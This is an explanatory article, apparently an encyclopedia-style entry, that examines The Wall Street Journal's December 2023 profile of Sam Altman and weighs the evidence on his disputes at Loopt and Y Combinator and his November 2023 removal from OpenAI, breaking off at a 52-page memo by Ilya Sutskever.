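# "Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets": The Wall Street Journal on Altman's Career Before and During the OpenAI Crisis

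## What did the Journal article say, and how was it sourced?

Sam Altman is an American entrepreneur and investor who has run OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, since 2019. Earlier, he co-founded Loopt in 2005, aged 19, after two years at Stanford University. Loopt made a phone app that showed people where their friends were, and Altman ran the company until its sale in 2012. From 2014 to 2019 he was president of Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in very young companies and trains their founders. He succeeded Paul Graham, who had founded YC with Jessica Livingston and others.

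On 24 December 2023 The Wall Street Journal published "Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets—With a Little Help From Bigshot Friends" online. The article covered Altman's record at Loopt, Y Combinator and OpenAI. OpenAI's board had dismissed him five weeks earlier and he had returned within a week, but the directors had still not explained in any detail what he had done wrong.

### The November 2023 removal

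OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money from investors, but left the nonprofit's board in charge of everything. The board answered to a mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) benefits all of humanity. In an ordinary company the directors answer to shareholders, so a chief executive who makes the shareholders rich is fairly safe. Most of OpenAI's directors were independent and owned no part of the company. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the for-profit arm, had no board seat.

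The bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman was one, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the chairman. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Brockman took no part in the meeting, as Fan and Nguyen note in their law review account of the episode. That left Sutskever and the three outsiders, four of the six directors and the smallest possible majority. Three other directors had left earlier in the year, and if they had stayed, four votes would not have been enough.

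The four directors acted on 17 November. In an announcement that OpenAI (2023) published that day, the board said a "deliberative review process" had led it to conclude that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors wrote that this had hindered the board's work and that they no longer had confidence in him. They thanked him for his many contributions but gave no example of what he had concealed or misstated. The phrase "consistently candid" was widely quoted, partly because the announcement offered little other explanation. A memo to staff, which the news site Axios obtained, added only that "malfeasance" was not the reason.

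Altman's removal lasted five days. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman but wanted to keep as an employee, resigned within hours. On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. The next day Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research team to lead, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors stepped down. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the removal. Under a deal reached by 22 November, Altman returned as chief executive but not to the board, and agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

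Altman and Bret Taylor described the new arrangements to staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, the economist Larry Summers joined the board, and D'Angelo stayed on. Altman wrote that he bore Sutskever "zero ill will". Taylor promised an independent review of the recent events, and on 8 December he announced that two WilmerHale lawyers would carry it out. They finished in March 2024, concluding that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The nonprofit kept its formal power throughout. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that it still controlled the for-profit after a financial reorganisation in October 2025.

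When the Journal article appeared, OpenAI's board had publicly accused Altman of not being candid but had not given details.

### The argument

Deepa Seetharaman and colleagues at the Journal examined Altman's earlier career. They argued that he had lost the confidence of several top leaders at each of the three organisations he had run, and that each time he had gone on to something bigger with the help of powerful allies.

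The phrase "lost the confidence of top leaders" is accurate for Loopt, Y Combinator and OpenAI, but it makes the three cases sound more alike than they were. At Loopt, according to the article, a group of senior employees asked the board to fire Altman, and the board kept him. At Y Combinator, the people who had given him the job wanted him gone, and he left. At OpenAI, Sutskever, a fellow director, took his complaints to other directors, who dismissed Altman and then, except for D'Angelo, lost their own seats.

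Altman's allies also differed. In the Loopt years, his important ally was Sequoia Capital, a large venture capital firm that had invested in the company. The Journal reported that Sequoia helped arrange Loopt's sale to another company in which Sequoia held a stake. Graham, who had been Altman's mentor, then put him in charge of Y Combinator. In November 2023, his allies included Brian Chesky, chief executive of the home-rental company Airbnb, and Ron Conway, a veteran start-up investor.

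That last episode, at least, can be confirmed without unnamed sources. In his message to OpenAI's staff in November, Altman thanked Chesky by name, among a handful of people who he said had "put their lives on hold". A year later, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune, Altman credited Chesky and Conway in a blog post with helping him through the crisis, writing that they "stopped me from making several mistakes and made none themselves". This is good evidence that well-connected friends mattered to his return, but it doesn't show whether the judgment they rescued him from was fair.

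The reporters make their case partly through presentation. The word "knack" in the headline presents the November 2023 removal as one instance of a habit. "Dodging bullets" suggests that the earlier complaints were real threats that he escaped, and "bigshot friends" suggests how he escaped them. The article opens with text messages between Altman and Chesky, so readers see the friendship before any of the accusations. It then covers Loopt, Y Combinator and OpenAI in chronological order. Readers have therefore met two earlier groups of unhappy colleagues before they reach the OpenAI directors' complaint, which makes "not consistently candid" look like the latest in a series.

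The article recounts Altman's career in chronological order, which is a natural choice and not evidence of much calculation. But a profile that opened with the 745 signatures on a letter demanding his return, then went back to the quarrels at Loopt, could have used the same facts to describe a leader with a few determined critics and many supporters.

### Who was speaking

The Journal said the article was based on interviews with dozens of executives, engineers, current and former employees, friends of Altman's and investors. That is a broad range of sources for a newspaper profile. But the figure covers the whole article, so readers can't tell from it how many people were behind any particular claim.

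The article names only a few of these people. Mark Jacobstein was Loopt's chief operating officer, and Patrick Chung was an early investor in the company. Graham and Livingston speak about Y Combinator. An OpenAI spokeswoman and a lawyer for Sutskever speak for their sides of the most recent dispute. Most of the others are "people familiar with the matter", a phrase newspapers use for sources whose identity the reporters know but have agreed not to print. Readers cannot tell whether such a source was in the room or heard about the meeting afterwards from a friend. They also cannot tell which sources had a motive, and in December 2023 almost anyone who knew OpenAI's business from the inside had taken a side.

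The named and unnamed sources support different parts of the story. The statement that senior Loopt employees twice asked the board to fire Altman rests on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Jacobstein, who is named, describes Altman's temperament. If Altman imagines a thing to be true, he told the reporters, "it sort of becomes true in his head". He was at least half admiring, though the quote sounds like a charge of dishonesty out of context. He called the trait extraordinary for entrepreneurs with very ambitious plans, and said that it "may or may not lead one to stretch", which can make people uncomfortable. His remark makes the complaints of other Loopt employees easier to believe, but it doesn't confirm that they went to the board, let alone that they were right.

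The Y Combinator episode has the firmest support, since the people who made the decision discuss it on the record. Graham and Livingston both acknowledged that Altman's departure was not simply his own idea. Graham said Livingston had taken the initiative, and he objected to the word "fired" because Altman had agreed to leave immediately, so only the name for the event is in dispute. The Journal cited no named source for a related claim, that Altman proposed becoming Y Combinator's chairman to ease his exit and announced the change in a post on the firm's website, although the partners had never agreed to it. The firm later deleted that part of the post. Outsiders can check the deletion, because web pages leave traces, but they can't check in the same way what the partners had agreed.

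The Journal's account of events at OpenAI relies mostly on unnamed sources. The paper reported that in early October 2023 Sutskever approached some of his fellow directors to recommend that they fire Altman, and cited roughly 20 examples of times he believed Altman had misled OpenAI's executives. It also reported that Sutskever was angry when Altman put a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, in charge of research. Sutskever complained to the other directors that this was typical of Altman, who he believed set employees against one another and promised the same resources or responsibilities to two executives at once. The Journal attributed this, too, to people familiar with the matter.

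The article also includes Altman's side. He has said that he runs OpenAI in a "dynamic" fashion, and the reporters explained that he sometimes gives people leadership roles for a time and later hires someone else for the job. He and Sutskever may well be describing the same management decisions. Sutskever may have seen a broken promise where Altman saw an arrangement that was always temporary, and deciding between them would require the original messages.

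For most of the article, though, the Journal gives Altman's replies secondhand, through people familiar with his thinking. This arrangement is common between newspapers and powerful subjects, but it means readers learn only roughly what Altman would say and cannot hold him to the wording. A direct answer might also have served Altman better than a paraphrase.

### What was new in December 2023

Much of this had already been reported. The Washington Post reported in November that Graham, Altman's mentor, had asked him to leave Y Combinator. Two weeks before the Journal article, the Post also reported complaints about Altman inside OpenAI. Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior* quotes the Post's unnamed sources as saying that the complaints were a major factor in the board's decision, and that several employees had told directors they feared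 retaliation from Altman. Bloomberg published a similar story at about the same time, citing a person familiar with the directors' thinking. The Post's sources also described distrust on the board. According to the summary in The Daily Beast's *OpenAI Senior Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was Psychologically Abusive Before Ouster*, some directors felt that Altman had lied to them as part of an effort to remove Toner, who had criticised OpenAI in a research paper. The evidence in Altman's favour included the employees' letter, signed by nearly the entire staff, and WilmerHale's later finding that his conduct did not require the board to dismiss him.

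Others had already reported that colleagues accused Altman of misleading them and that he had left Y Combinator under pressure. The Post had also connected the two in November, presenting his past as a clue to the OpenAI board's reasons for firing him. The Journal extended the story back to Loopt. Rumours of trouble there had circulated for years, but the two appeals to Loopt's board were new. Without them, the Journal would have had only two episodes and much weaker grounds for presenting them as a series.

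The Journal's new material on Y Combinator was Livingston's part in the decision and the dispute over the chairman's title. The dispute had some bearing on the OpenAI crisis because it concerned a 2019 public statement about Altman's own position that the firm's partners had reportedly not approved, and the OpenAI board's complaint was also about his candour. The Journal added that even some close associates, including the investor Peter Thiel, had gone for years without knowing how Altman came to leave.

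The most consequential new detail was that Sutskever's list contained roughly 20 examples. Earlier coverage had mentioned that he resented Pachocki's promotion, so the whole crisis could be attributed to injured pride. A list covering several years is harder to explain that way. Still, it was a list of what Sutskever believed, and he had since apologised for acting on it. Readers in December 2023 learned how long the list was and how Sutskever interpreted one promotion, but they could not examine the examples themselves.

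## What happened at Loopt?

In 2005, Altman was a second-year computer science student at Stanford and had just learned that all American mobile phones would soon have GPS. He announced this from the stage at a campus event for entrepreneurs, holding up a flip phone, and asked anyone interested to help him find a use for the technology. He and his co-founders settled on Loopt, an app for finding friends.

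The founders then entered a student business competition. One of the judges, Patrick Chung, had just joined the venture capital firm New Enterprise Associates (NEA), and NEA and Sequoia together offered the team $5 million. Y Combinator, which had just opened, also invested early and included Loopt in its first group of eight companies. Altman left Stanford to run the business.

Keach Hagey, a Journal reporter, tells the rest of the story in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. Pedro Doria's wiki has a long summary of her Loopt chapters, on a page titled *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*. The summary is unofficial and looks machine-written, so its details are less reliable than direct quotations from the book. According to the summary, NEA and Sequoia got half the company for their money, which was a lot even for such a young company, and Altman insisted that Chung have a seat on the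 board.

Before the iPhone, phone networks decided which apps their customers could use. Loopt had to win over each network and adapt its app to many incompatible handsets. It signed up Boost Mobile first and later AT&T and Verizon, but many users dropped the app because they liked seeing where their friends were but didn't like being visible all the time themselves. In 2008 Apple had Altman present at its developers' conference, and downloads jumped. But the iPhone did not let other companies' apps run in the background, which was a serious problem for a service meant to be always on. The following spring, a rival called Foursquare, which let users choose when to share their location, became the most talked-about location app, and Loopt's attempt to imitate it failed.

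On 9 March 2012, Green Dot, a financial technology company, announced it was buying Loopt for $43.4 million in cash. Pedro Doria's wiki suggests that Green Dot mainly wanted the engineers. The app was to close. Altman had earlier turned down an approach from Facebook at around $150 million because he still hoped to build a large independent company.

### The complaints

*Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the senior employees who twice asked the board to fire Altman objected to what they called "deceptive and chaotic behavior".

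The complaints about chaos concerned Altman's habit of pursuing side projects, which critics inside the company called "shiny-object syndrome". The Journal reported that he at one point diverted engineers to work on a dating app, and that some executives felt this came at the expense of Loopt's main product. The project was probably Loopt Mix, which Pedro Doria's wiki describes as an app for meeting people nearby. Some employees privately called it a "dating app".

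The complaints about deception were vaguer. Senior executives told the board that Altman at times failed to tell the truth, sometimes about matters so small that one person compared them to paper cuts. At one point they threatened to leave unless the board removed him. The board backed Altman, and he stayed until Loopt was sold.

People familiar with Altman's thinking told the Journal that he did not recall any employee complaints beyond the normal annual review of the chief executive.

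The paper-cut comparison makes the untruths sound trivial, and the reporters describe no lie to a customer or an investor. But people who work closely with a chief executive have to rely on what he tells them every day, so many small falsehoods could wear them down more than one large one. The executives' threat to resign suggests that they felt this way. The reporters give no examples, though, so an outsider can't tell whether Altman was lying, exaggerating or changing his mind without telling anyone.

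Jacobstein, the chief operating officer, gave the Journal something close to an explanation when he said that what Altman imagines "sort of becomes true in his head." On this account, Altman believed what he was saying and did not set out to deceive anyone, though colleagues who later found out that it was wrong might well call it deception. Hagey's book apparently gives an example of the trait, which Jacobstein at least half admired. While Altman was still struggling to run Loopt, he was talking to Jacobstein about nuclear fusion and a cure for baldness.

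Chung was warmer, telling the Journal that he still saw in Altman what he had seen in the 19-year-old, "an intensely focused and brilliant person". The tribute sounds sincere, and Chung knew Altman well, but it isn't evidence either way about whether Altman was straight with his staff. If Chung did have the board seat that Altman reportedly demanded for him, he was also one of the people the employees were complaining to.

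### Sequoia's part

The Journal article describes Sequoia as one of the most important relationships Altman formed at Loopt. Greg McAdoo, the partner who represented Sequoia on Loopt's board, led the firm's investment in Y Combinator around the same time. Altman became a scout for Sequoia, looking for promising young companies. He helped the firm make its first investment in Stripe, a payments company that became one of the most valuable start-ups in the United States. Michael Moritz, who led Sequoia, advised Altman personally. When Loopt had trouble finding a buyer, Moritz helped arrange its sale to Green Dot, another company Sequoia had backed.

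The Journal reported Sequoia's support for keeping Altman but not the reasons for it. Pedro Doria's wiki gives two. The directors saw blind spots in Altman, but they believed that replacing a founder at that stage usually destroyed more value than it created. McAdoo also wanted to keep Altman because Altman had become Sequoia's link to Graham and Y Combinator. Through him, the firm got to know Graham better and eventually invested in Y Combinator, which gave it a stake in a stream of new companies.

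McAdoo's belief about replacing founders concerns Loopt's interests, and many investors share it. His other reason has little to do with whether Altman was running Loopt well. Stripe, at least, can't have been part of that reason, because it was founded in about 2010 and the second appeal, by Hagey's account, came in spring 2009.

A director could have voted to keep Altman for either reason while believing everything the employees said about his small untruths. So the board's support is weak evidence that he was honest, although it does show that experienced investors thought he was worth keeping despite the complaints.

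### Hartree's objection

The Loopt story reached a wider audience in 2024, when Helen Toner repeated it in a podcast interview. Peter Hartree (2024) assessed her claims one by one in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*. He wrote that the Loopt testimony was anonymous and given more than ten years after the events, and that people at start-ups fall out all the time, which he called the most common cause of failure. He said he would not read much into the claim until more details emerged.

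In cases like this, Hartree gave weight only to specific accusations backed by evidence, or to credible witnesses who gave their names. He guessed that at almost any large American company, a journalist could find five or more employees willing to anonymously call the chief executive manipulative.

This is a sensible rule for complaints about somebody's character, but it fits the Loopt claim less well because the Journal's sources were also describing an event. People are unlikely to misremember, even after ten years, whether senior staff asked the board for a new chief executive, though they may have forgotten who said what. Very few management teams do that twice. Hartree's objection applies better to the word "deceptive", which is the employees' judgment and for which the Journal gave no example.

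### What *The Optimist* adds

A year after Hartree wrote, Hagey's biography supplied some of the details he had asked for. Transformer's *Book Review*, published in May 2025, quotes her on both appeals. In the first, much of the senior management told the directors that Altman "sometimes said things that weren't true". In the second, a dozen senior people wanted a new chief executive.

A dozen people was a large group for Loopt. The company had about 56 employees at the end of 2011, and if it was close to that size in 2009, the dozen must have included much of its management. That makes it harder to attribute the appeals to one or two people with a grudge.

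In the Journal's version, employees twice urged the board to fire Altman. In Transformer's quotations, the first group complained about his honesty and only the second called for a new chief executive, though the first may have asked for his removal as well. Pedro Doria's wiki calls the first episode a revolt that the board ignored. It gives no date for the revolt but places it before the story of the iPhone app.

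The wiki describes the second appeal in much more detail. In spring 2009 the dozen employees met the board at Sequoia and argued, in effect, that Altman should no longer be chief executive. They disagreed with him partly over strategy. Loopt had a sideline helping phone networks locate handsets more cheaply, which was one of its few dependable sources of revenue. Some engineers wanted to build a steady business around it and sell the company for a respectable sum. Altman and his investors refused because they didn't think that business could become very large. The employees were therefore appealing to directors who had already sided with Altman on the main business question.

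They also felt that he cared too little about profit, scattered the company's effort across new projects and had too little sympathy for the people who had to cope with the results. These are serious criticisms of a chief executive, but none is an accusation of lying. If the summary is accurate, the charge of deception was made mainly in the first appeal, and the second was mostly about chaos and strategy. The Journal's phrase "deceptive and chaotic" combines the two.

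Another source of mistrust was a dispute involving AdWhirl, a mobile advertising company started by two former Loopt employees. A competitor, AdMob, accused AdWhirl of improperly taking code from AdMob's software tools. Altman was close to one of AdWhirl's founders, and some Loopt employees suspected he had known about the code. He denied any prior knowledge. Sequoia helped broker a deal that settled the dispute.

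Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist* gives this episode a much bigger role, with Altman narrowly avoiding removal over allegations that he had helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code. That is a far more serious charge than paper cuts, and the review does not mention his denial. The review is also only one paragraph on a 368-page book, and it covers the episode in a single sentence. The longer account, in which the affair deepened existing mistrust, is more plausible and fits better with the Journal article, which never mentions stolen code. Neither the review nor the summary reports any finding that Altman took part.

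The biography partly answers Hartree's objection. It gives a date and a number for the second appeal and explains what the quarrel was about and why the directors kept Altman. But neither Transformer nor the wiki names anyone who complained or gives an example of an untruth. Hagey also works for the Journal, which broke the story, and some of the same people may have spoken to both her and the paper, so the book is not a fully independent check.

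### Altman's recollections

Altman has talked about Loopt on The Social Radars, the podcast that Livingston presents with Carolynn Levy, who had been Loopt's lawyer and often attended its board meetings. Levy recalled sitting through dull reports on the phone networks, looking across at Altman and thinking that he seemed very stressed. When she asked whether he had been bored too, he said that he was probably stressed, but also "incredibly bored". He learned from Loopt never again to run a company that depended on selling to a few others with "total control over your destiny".

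Altman's answer supports part of Hagey's account. Some of his engineers thought the work for the phone networks was Loopt's soundest business, and he has now said how much he disliked depending on those networks. That evidence alone makes a bitter disagreement over strategy easy to believe.

Nobody mentioned the appeals in this exchange, and Livingston soon moved on to Y Combinator. The omission means little, because the presenters were old friends and colleagues of Altman's, the tone was affectionate, and a company's former lawyer is not free to discuss what its directors heard in confidence.

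Altman told the Journal that he remembers nothing beyond the usual annual reviews. That is hard to reconcile with a dozen of his senior staff meeting the board to ask for his replacement, unless he never learned what they had asked for. This is possible, since directors who had decided to keep a young founder might have softened the message and passed it on as criticism in his next review. McAdoo and the other directors would know what they told him, but neither the Journal article nor the wiki's summary includes their account.

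## Was Altman fired from Y Combinator?

Graham started trying to hire Altman in 2012, when the sale of Loopt left Altman free, and took more than a year to persuade him. In *Sam Altman for President*, published in February 2014, Graham introduced him to YC's readers as the person he went to for a second opinion about a hard problem. The choice surprised many people in Silicon Valley, according to the Journal, because Altman had never run a successful start-up. Altman left five years later, and the people involved still disagree about how he left.

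### The presidency

YC makes small investments in a very large number of companies. *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator* (Somerville, 2019), a Reuters report, says that by 2019 YC was offering each company $150,000 and a three-month programme of advice. Its successes included Airbnb and the file-storage company Dropbox. Whoever runs YC meets promising founders before most investors do, and both groups want his help.

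According to the Journal, Altman made as many as 20 introductions a day. He advised Chesky during Airbnb's rapid growth. He also helped Brockman, Stripe's former chief technology officer, sell his Stripe shares for a lot of money to buyers that included YC. Brockman later co-founded OpenAI. Both men sided with Altman in November 2023, so two of the friendships that mattered most that week had grown stronger while he was at YC.

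Altman also went looking for companies to bring into the firm, whereas Graham had mostly waited for founders to apply. Altman told The Social Radars that he had visited all four private nuclear fusion companies he knew of and recruited the one he liked best, Helion. He brought in the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in much the same way.

Altman said the hardest part of the job was fighting start-ups' investors on the founders' behalf, which took "a shocking amount" of his time. The investors disliked him for it but usually backed down, because "you have this hammer of the whole YC community". An investor who treated one YC founder badly risked his reputation with all the others. When the software entrepreneur Parker Conrad was in a bitter dispute over his former company, Zenefits, Altman took the matter to Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley.

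Admirers thought he was exceptionally good at this work. One of them, Keith Rabois of the investment firm Founders Fund, ranked Altman among the five best people in Silicon Valley at spotting talent, according to *Sam Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*, a November 2023 Washington Post report reprinted by Gulf News. Rabois said that if Altman was polarising, it was because he was "young, successful and ambitious, and people are envious".

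*Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026) reports what Altman told Fortune that September about the limits of his power in the job. YC owned only a small part of each start-up, so he could warn a founder about a mistake but couldn't order him to correct it. "At best you can govern—you don't get to, like, rule," he said. He called this a very important lesson for running OpenAI, which has to deal with governments, investors and competitors who want different things.

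He was talking about the start-ups. Inside YC he did have authority, and some of his partners disliked the way he used it.

### What the partners resented

One grievance, the Journal reported, was that Altman barred other partners from running their own funds, though he had kept his own venture capital firm, Hydrazine, when he became president. He had launched it in 2012 with Thiel as its first backer. The partners he barred included Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, and Garry Tan, who later became YC's chief executive. Neither responded to the paper's requests for comment.

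The Post's sources made a related complaint, that Altman used a fund he had created with his brother to invest personally in start-ups he discovered through YC. The reporters called this "a kind of double-dipping", but added that other founders had done the same, that YC later limited the practice, and that it had nothing to do with his departure. The Journal's charge that he denied his colleagues something he allowed himself is more awkward. Hydrazine was already two years old when he took over YC, which may explain why he kept it, but doesn't explain why his colleagues couldn't have funds too.

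YC Research, a nonprofit Altman created in 2015, caused a different sort of trouble. The Journal described it as an incubator for his own projects, which ran without the involvement of YC's longtime partners, and reported that the partners worried he was straying too far from the firm's main business. Altman wrote publicly about the nonprofit in *YC Changes*, a post on the firm's blog. It was supporting four groups, he wrote: OpenAI, a study of basic income, a computing research group called HARC, and a project on cities. He said this was slightly ahead of schedule and that he expected to add a couple more.

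OpenAI then took up more and more of his time. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that by early 2018 Altman was barely present at YC's headquarters in Mountain View, and longtime partners were losing faith in him as a leader. The Post's sources also said his absenteeism annoyed his peers and some of the start-ups he was supposed to be helping. One source described his management as "all about prioritizing what's in it for me".

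Altman remembers those years very differently. He told The Social Radars that much of his time at YC was a blur of phone calls about other people's problems, and that founders still get in touch to say he changed their companies or careers. The two accounts may describe different periods. He was president for almost two years before OpenAI existed, so a founder who joined in 2014 could easily have had a more attentive president than one who joined in 2018.

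### Accounts of the exit

The Post published its story on 22 November 2023, the day Altman announced his return to OpenAI. Three people familiar with the incident said that Graham had flown from the United Kingdom to San Francisco to remove Altman because he was concerned that Altman was putting his own interests ahead of YC's. Graham did not respond to the paper's request for comment. The original headline, which Hartree quotes, began "Sam Altman's been fired before", and people kept using the word "fired".

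A month later the Journal reported that the firm's leaders had asked Altman to resign, after partners alleged that he had put personal projects, including OpenAI, ahead of his duties. This time Graham commented, saying that it was Livingston's doing and that "fired" was the wrong word "because he agreed immediately". Livingston confirmed Graham's account.

In May 2024, after Helen Toner repeated on a podcast that YC had fired Altman, Graham published a longer version of his account, which Hartree reproduces. Graham wrote that Altman had been running both YC and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced that it would have a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, Livingston told him that if he was going to work there full-time, YC should find someone else to run it, and he agreed. Graham added that it would also have been fine if Altman had chosen to hand OpenAI to another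 chief executive. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," he wrote.

Graham returned to the subject in April 2026, when The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman's trustworthiness by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, summarised Graham's posts on X from that week, in which Graham again insisted that YC had not removed Altman and that Altman could have stayed if he had found someone else to run OpenAI.

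In all of these accounts, YC's side started the conversation that led to Altman's departure, and OpenAI was at least a large part of the reason. No one accused him of fraud or of a single disqualifying act.

The accounts conflict over who told Altman, but whether he could have stayed matters more. Graham may have made the trip and left the talking to Livingston, or the Post's sources may have assumed that Graham did it because he was better known. The Post's version is that Graham had already decided when he arrived, while Graham says the decision was Altman's.

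Graham's sequence of events seems to conflict with the dates. YC announced on Friday 8 March 2019 that Altman was stepping down as president, and OpenAI announced its for-profit arm on Monday 11 March. If Livingston spoke to Altman only after OpenAI's announcement, YC had already announced his departure. Graham was probably writing loosely, and Altman had told him and Livingston about the plan before it was public. His statement can't be used as an exact chronology, but a small slip about events five years earlier is no sign of bad faith.

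It also leaves out the year before. If Altman was barely at YC's headquarters by early 2018, some partners had been unhappy for a long time when the for-profit plan came up. The plan may have prompted the conversation without being the only reason for it. Graham, who had retired from running the firm, could have been sincerely happy for Altman to stay while partners who worked there every day were not.

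### Does a choice of this kind count as a firing?

Hartree thought the claim that YC fired Altman was simply false. He argued that if it were true, Graham and Livingston would have no obvious reason to defend Altman. They are rich and powerful, and he thought they would react aggressively to any attempt to pressure them.

There is a good argument for this view even without relying on their characters. A person who has been fired can't normally keep the job by giving up another one. Most organisations would expect a president to work for them full-time, and asking him to choose between two demanding jobs implies nothing about his honesty. YC had generously let him do both for years.

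However, Altman did not choose the timing or the terms. One of the Post's sources said he saw OpenAI as his life's mission, and if his colleagues knew that, they could guess he would choose it. An ultimatum with a predictable answer is a common way to ease someone out while letting everyone say he left by agreement. Graham's remark that Altman "agreed immediately" doesn't settle the question, since someone asked to resign can also agree immediately.

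The evidence for the offer to stay is also weaker than it looks. By Graham's account, Livingston had the conversation with Altman, but the statement she confirmed to the Journal was Graham's short one from December 2023, which doesn't mention an offer. The offer first appears in Graham's post of May 2024. Livingston has shown no hostility to Altman since he left. When she interviewed him for The Social Radars around the end of 2024, she called him one of the most formidable founders she knew, and moved from his fondest memories of YC straight to OpenAI without asking how he came to leave. That fits either a friendly parting or a difficult one that two old friends have put behind them.

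Gruber has since suggested a reason for Graham's loyalty that Hartree did not consider. YC owns part of OpenAI. An unnamed person who knows several OpenAI investors told Gruber that the holding was about 0.6 per cent, which would be worth over $5 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Gruber thought journalists who quote Graham on Altman's character should mention this, though he did not think it made Graham's opinion worthless. He also wrote that Graham personally has billions at stake. That doesn't follow from his figures, because the $5 billion is the value of YC's whole holding and he does not give Graham's share of it, though even a modest share would be a lot of money.

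At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Altman acknowledged having an indirect stake in OpenAI through YC, Tech Brew reported. Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 by testifying that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman's lawyers accused Musk's side of making "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". Hartree, who had examined the Senate exchange two years earlier, found it ambiguous. A senator had casually asked whether Altman made a lot of money, and Altman's answer was true of direct ownership, but a fuller answer would have mentioned his indirect interests.

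Gruber also noticed that Graham did not say Altman was honest in April 2026. Graham said only that YC had not removed him, although he was replying to an article about Altman's honesty. The observation is fair, since Graham had plenty of opportunity to say more. But it's weak evidence of what Graham thinks, because he was correcting a particular claim about YC.

"Fired" is probably too strong. Graham and Livingston are the only people who have described the conversation under their own names, and they reject the word. But the official version in 2019, that Altman was leaving to spend more time on OpenAI, left out that YC had made him choose between the two. The Journal's argument depends on his partners having lost confidence in him, which could be true whether or not "fired" is the right word. Graham has neither confirmed nor denied that they did.

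### The chairman's title

Most of the complaints from YC are about divided attention and self-interest. A president can neglect his job, or keep a fund his colleagues envy, without saying anything untrue. The announcement that Altman would become chairman is different because it was a public statement of fact, and the Journal reported that the partners had never agreed to it.

Modgil's *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator's President Sam Altman to step down* preserved the original wording of the post about the change. The post said that "Sam is transitioning to Chairman of YC" and that he had handed his operational duties to other partners. He would have more time for OpenAI while remaining responsible, "along with the rest of the partnership", for YC's long-term success. The post assured readers that little would change in practice because YC was run as a partnership.

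The post appeared on YC's own website and referred to Altman in the third person, so outsiders naturally read it as a statement from YC. Somerville reported for Reuters the same day that YC had said he would be "remaining chairman", although he had been president until then. But according to the Journal, Altman had published the post pre-emptively, so although it mentioned the partnership twice, it may have announced something the partnership had not approved.

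The title of chairman was gone by late spring. On 20 May 2019, Altman (2019) announced on the same blog that Geoff Ralston, a YC partner for eight years, was taking over as president. He praised Ralston and wrote that he cared about YC more than he had thought he would care about any organisation. He said only that he himself would "of course, remain an advisor". He did not mention being chairman or explain what had happened to the plan his colleagues had supposedly settled ten weeks earlier.

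The May post therefore supports part of the Journal's account. YC had announced Altman as chairman in March, and by May he was describing himself as an adviser. The post doesn't show why his title changed. The partners may never have agreed to make him chairman, as the Journal reported, or some may have agreed and later changed their minds. Altman may also have mistaken a sympathetic conversation with one or two partners for the consent of the whole firm, which would be careless but not dishonest. The Journal printed no reply from him about this, and Graham's statements about Altman's departure address whether he was fired, not the title. The partners who were at YC in March 2019 would know whether anyone had asked them to approve it.

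## Does the OpenAI firing fit the same pattern?

The dispute over the chairman's title at YC was about whether one of Altman's statements was true, whereas OpenAI's directors doubted many of his statements. Several people involved in the firing have since testified under oath. There is much more evidence about the firing than about Loopt or YC, and some of it corrects the Journal's account.

### What the directors had heard

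According to *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets*, some directors were already uneasy when Sutskever came to them with his roughly 20 examples. Earlier board members had often talked with OpenAI's executives without informing Altman. But during the pandemic, when McCauley was trying to get to know the staff, Altman told her that he needed to know if directors spoke to employees. Some directors thought he was trying to limit the board's power. Many chief executives would want to know this too, but OpenAI's outside directors had other jobs, and without those conversations they depended heavily on Altman for information.

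Other senior executives raised similar concerns around the same time as Sutskever, and some considered leaving. Sutskever's complaints included Pachocki's promotion and Altman's alleged habit of promising the same thing to two people.

The most specific allegation concerned Toner. In October 2023 she co-wrote a research paper that was more favorable to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, than to OpenAI. The Journal reported that Altman then gave one director the false impression that another wanted Toner off the board. The New York Times, which Hartree quotes, identified the second director as McCauley and reported that she told colleagues the claim was "absolutely false".

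OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the senior leadership had unanimously asked for Altman's return, and that this support showed he was an effective chief executive. That may be so, but the directors had questioned his candour. Sutskever's lawyer, Alex Weingarten, said his client had taken responsibility for his part in the board's actions and believed Altman was the right leader. Weingarten also called some accounts of Sutskever's actions inaccurate, without saying which.

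### The Sutskever memo

The Journal reported that Sutskever approached the directors. Weingarten later told the Times this was "categorically false". Sutskever gave his own account on 1 October 2025, when lawyers questioned him under oath for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he had discussed Altman with the three outside directors, and that D'Angelo, or perhaps all three, then asked him to collect supporting screenshots. The result was a 52-page memo.

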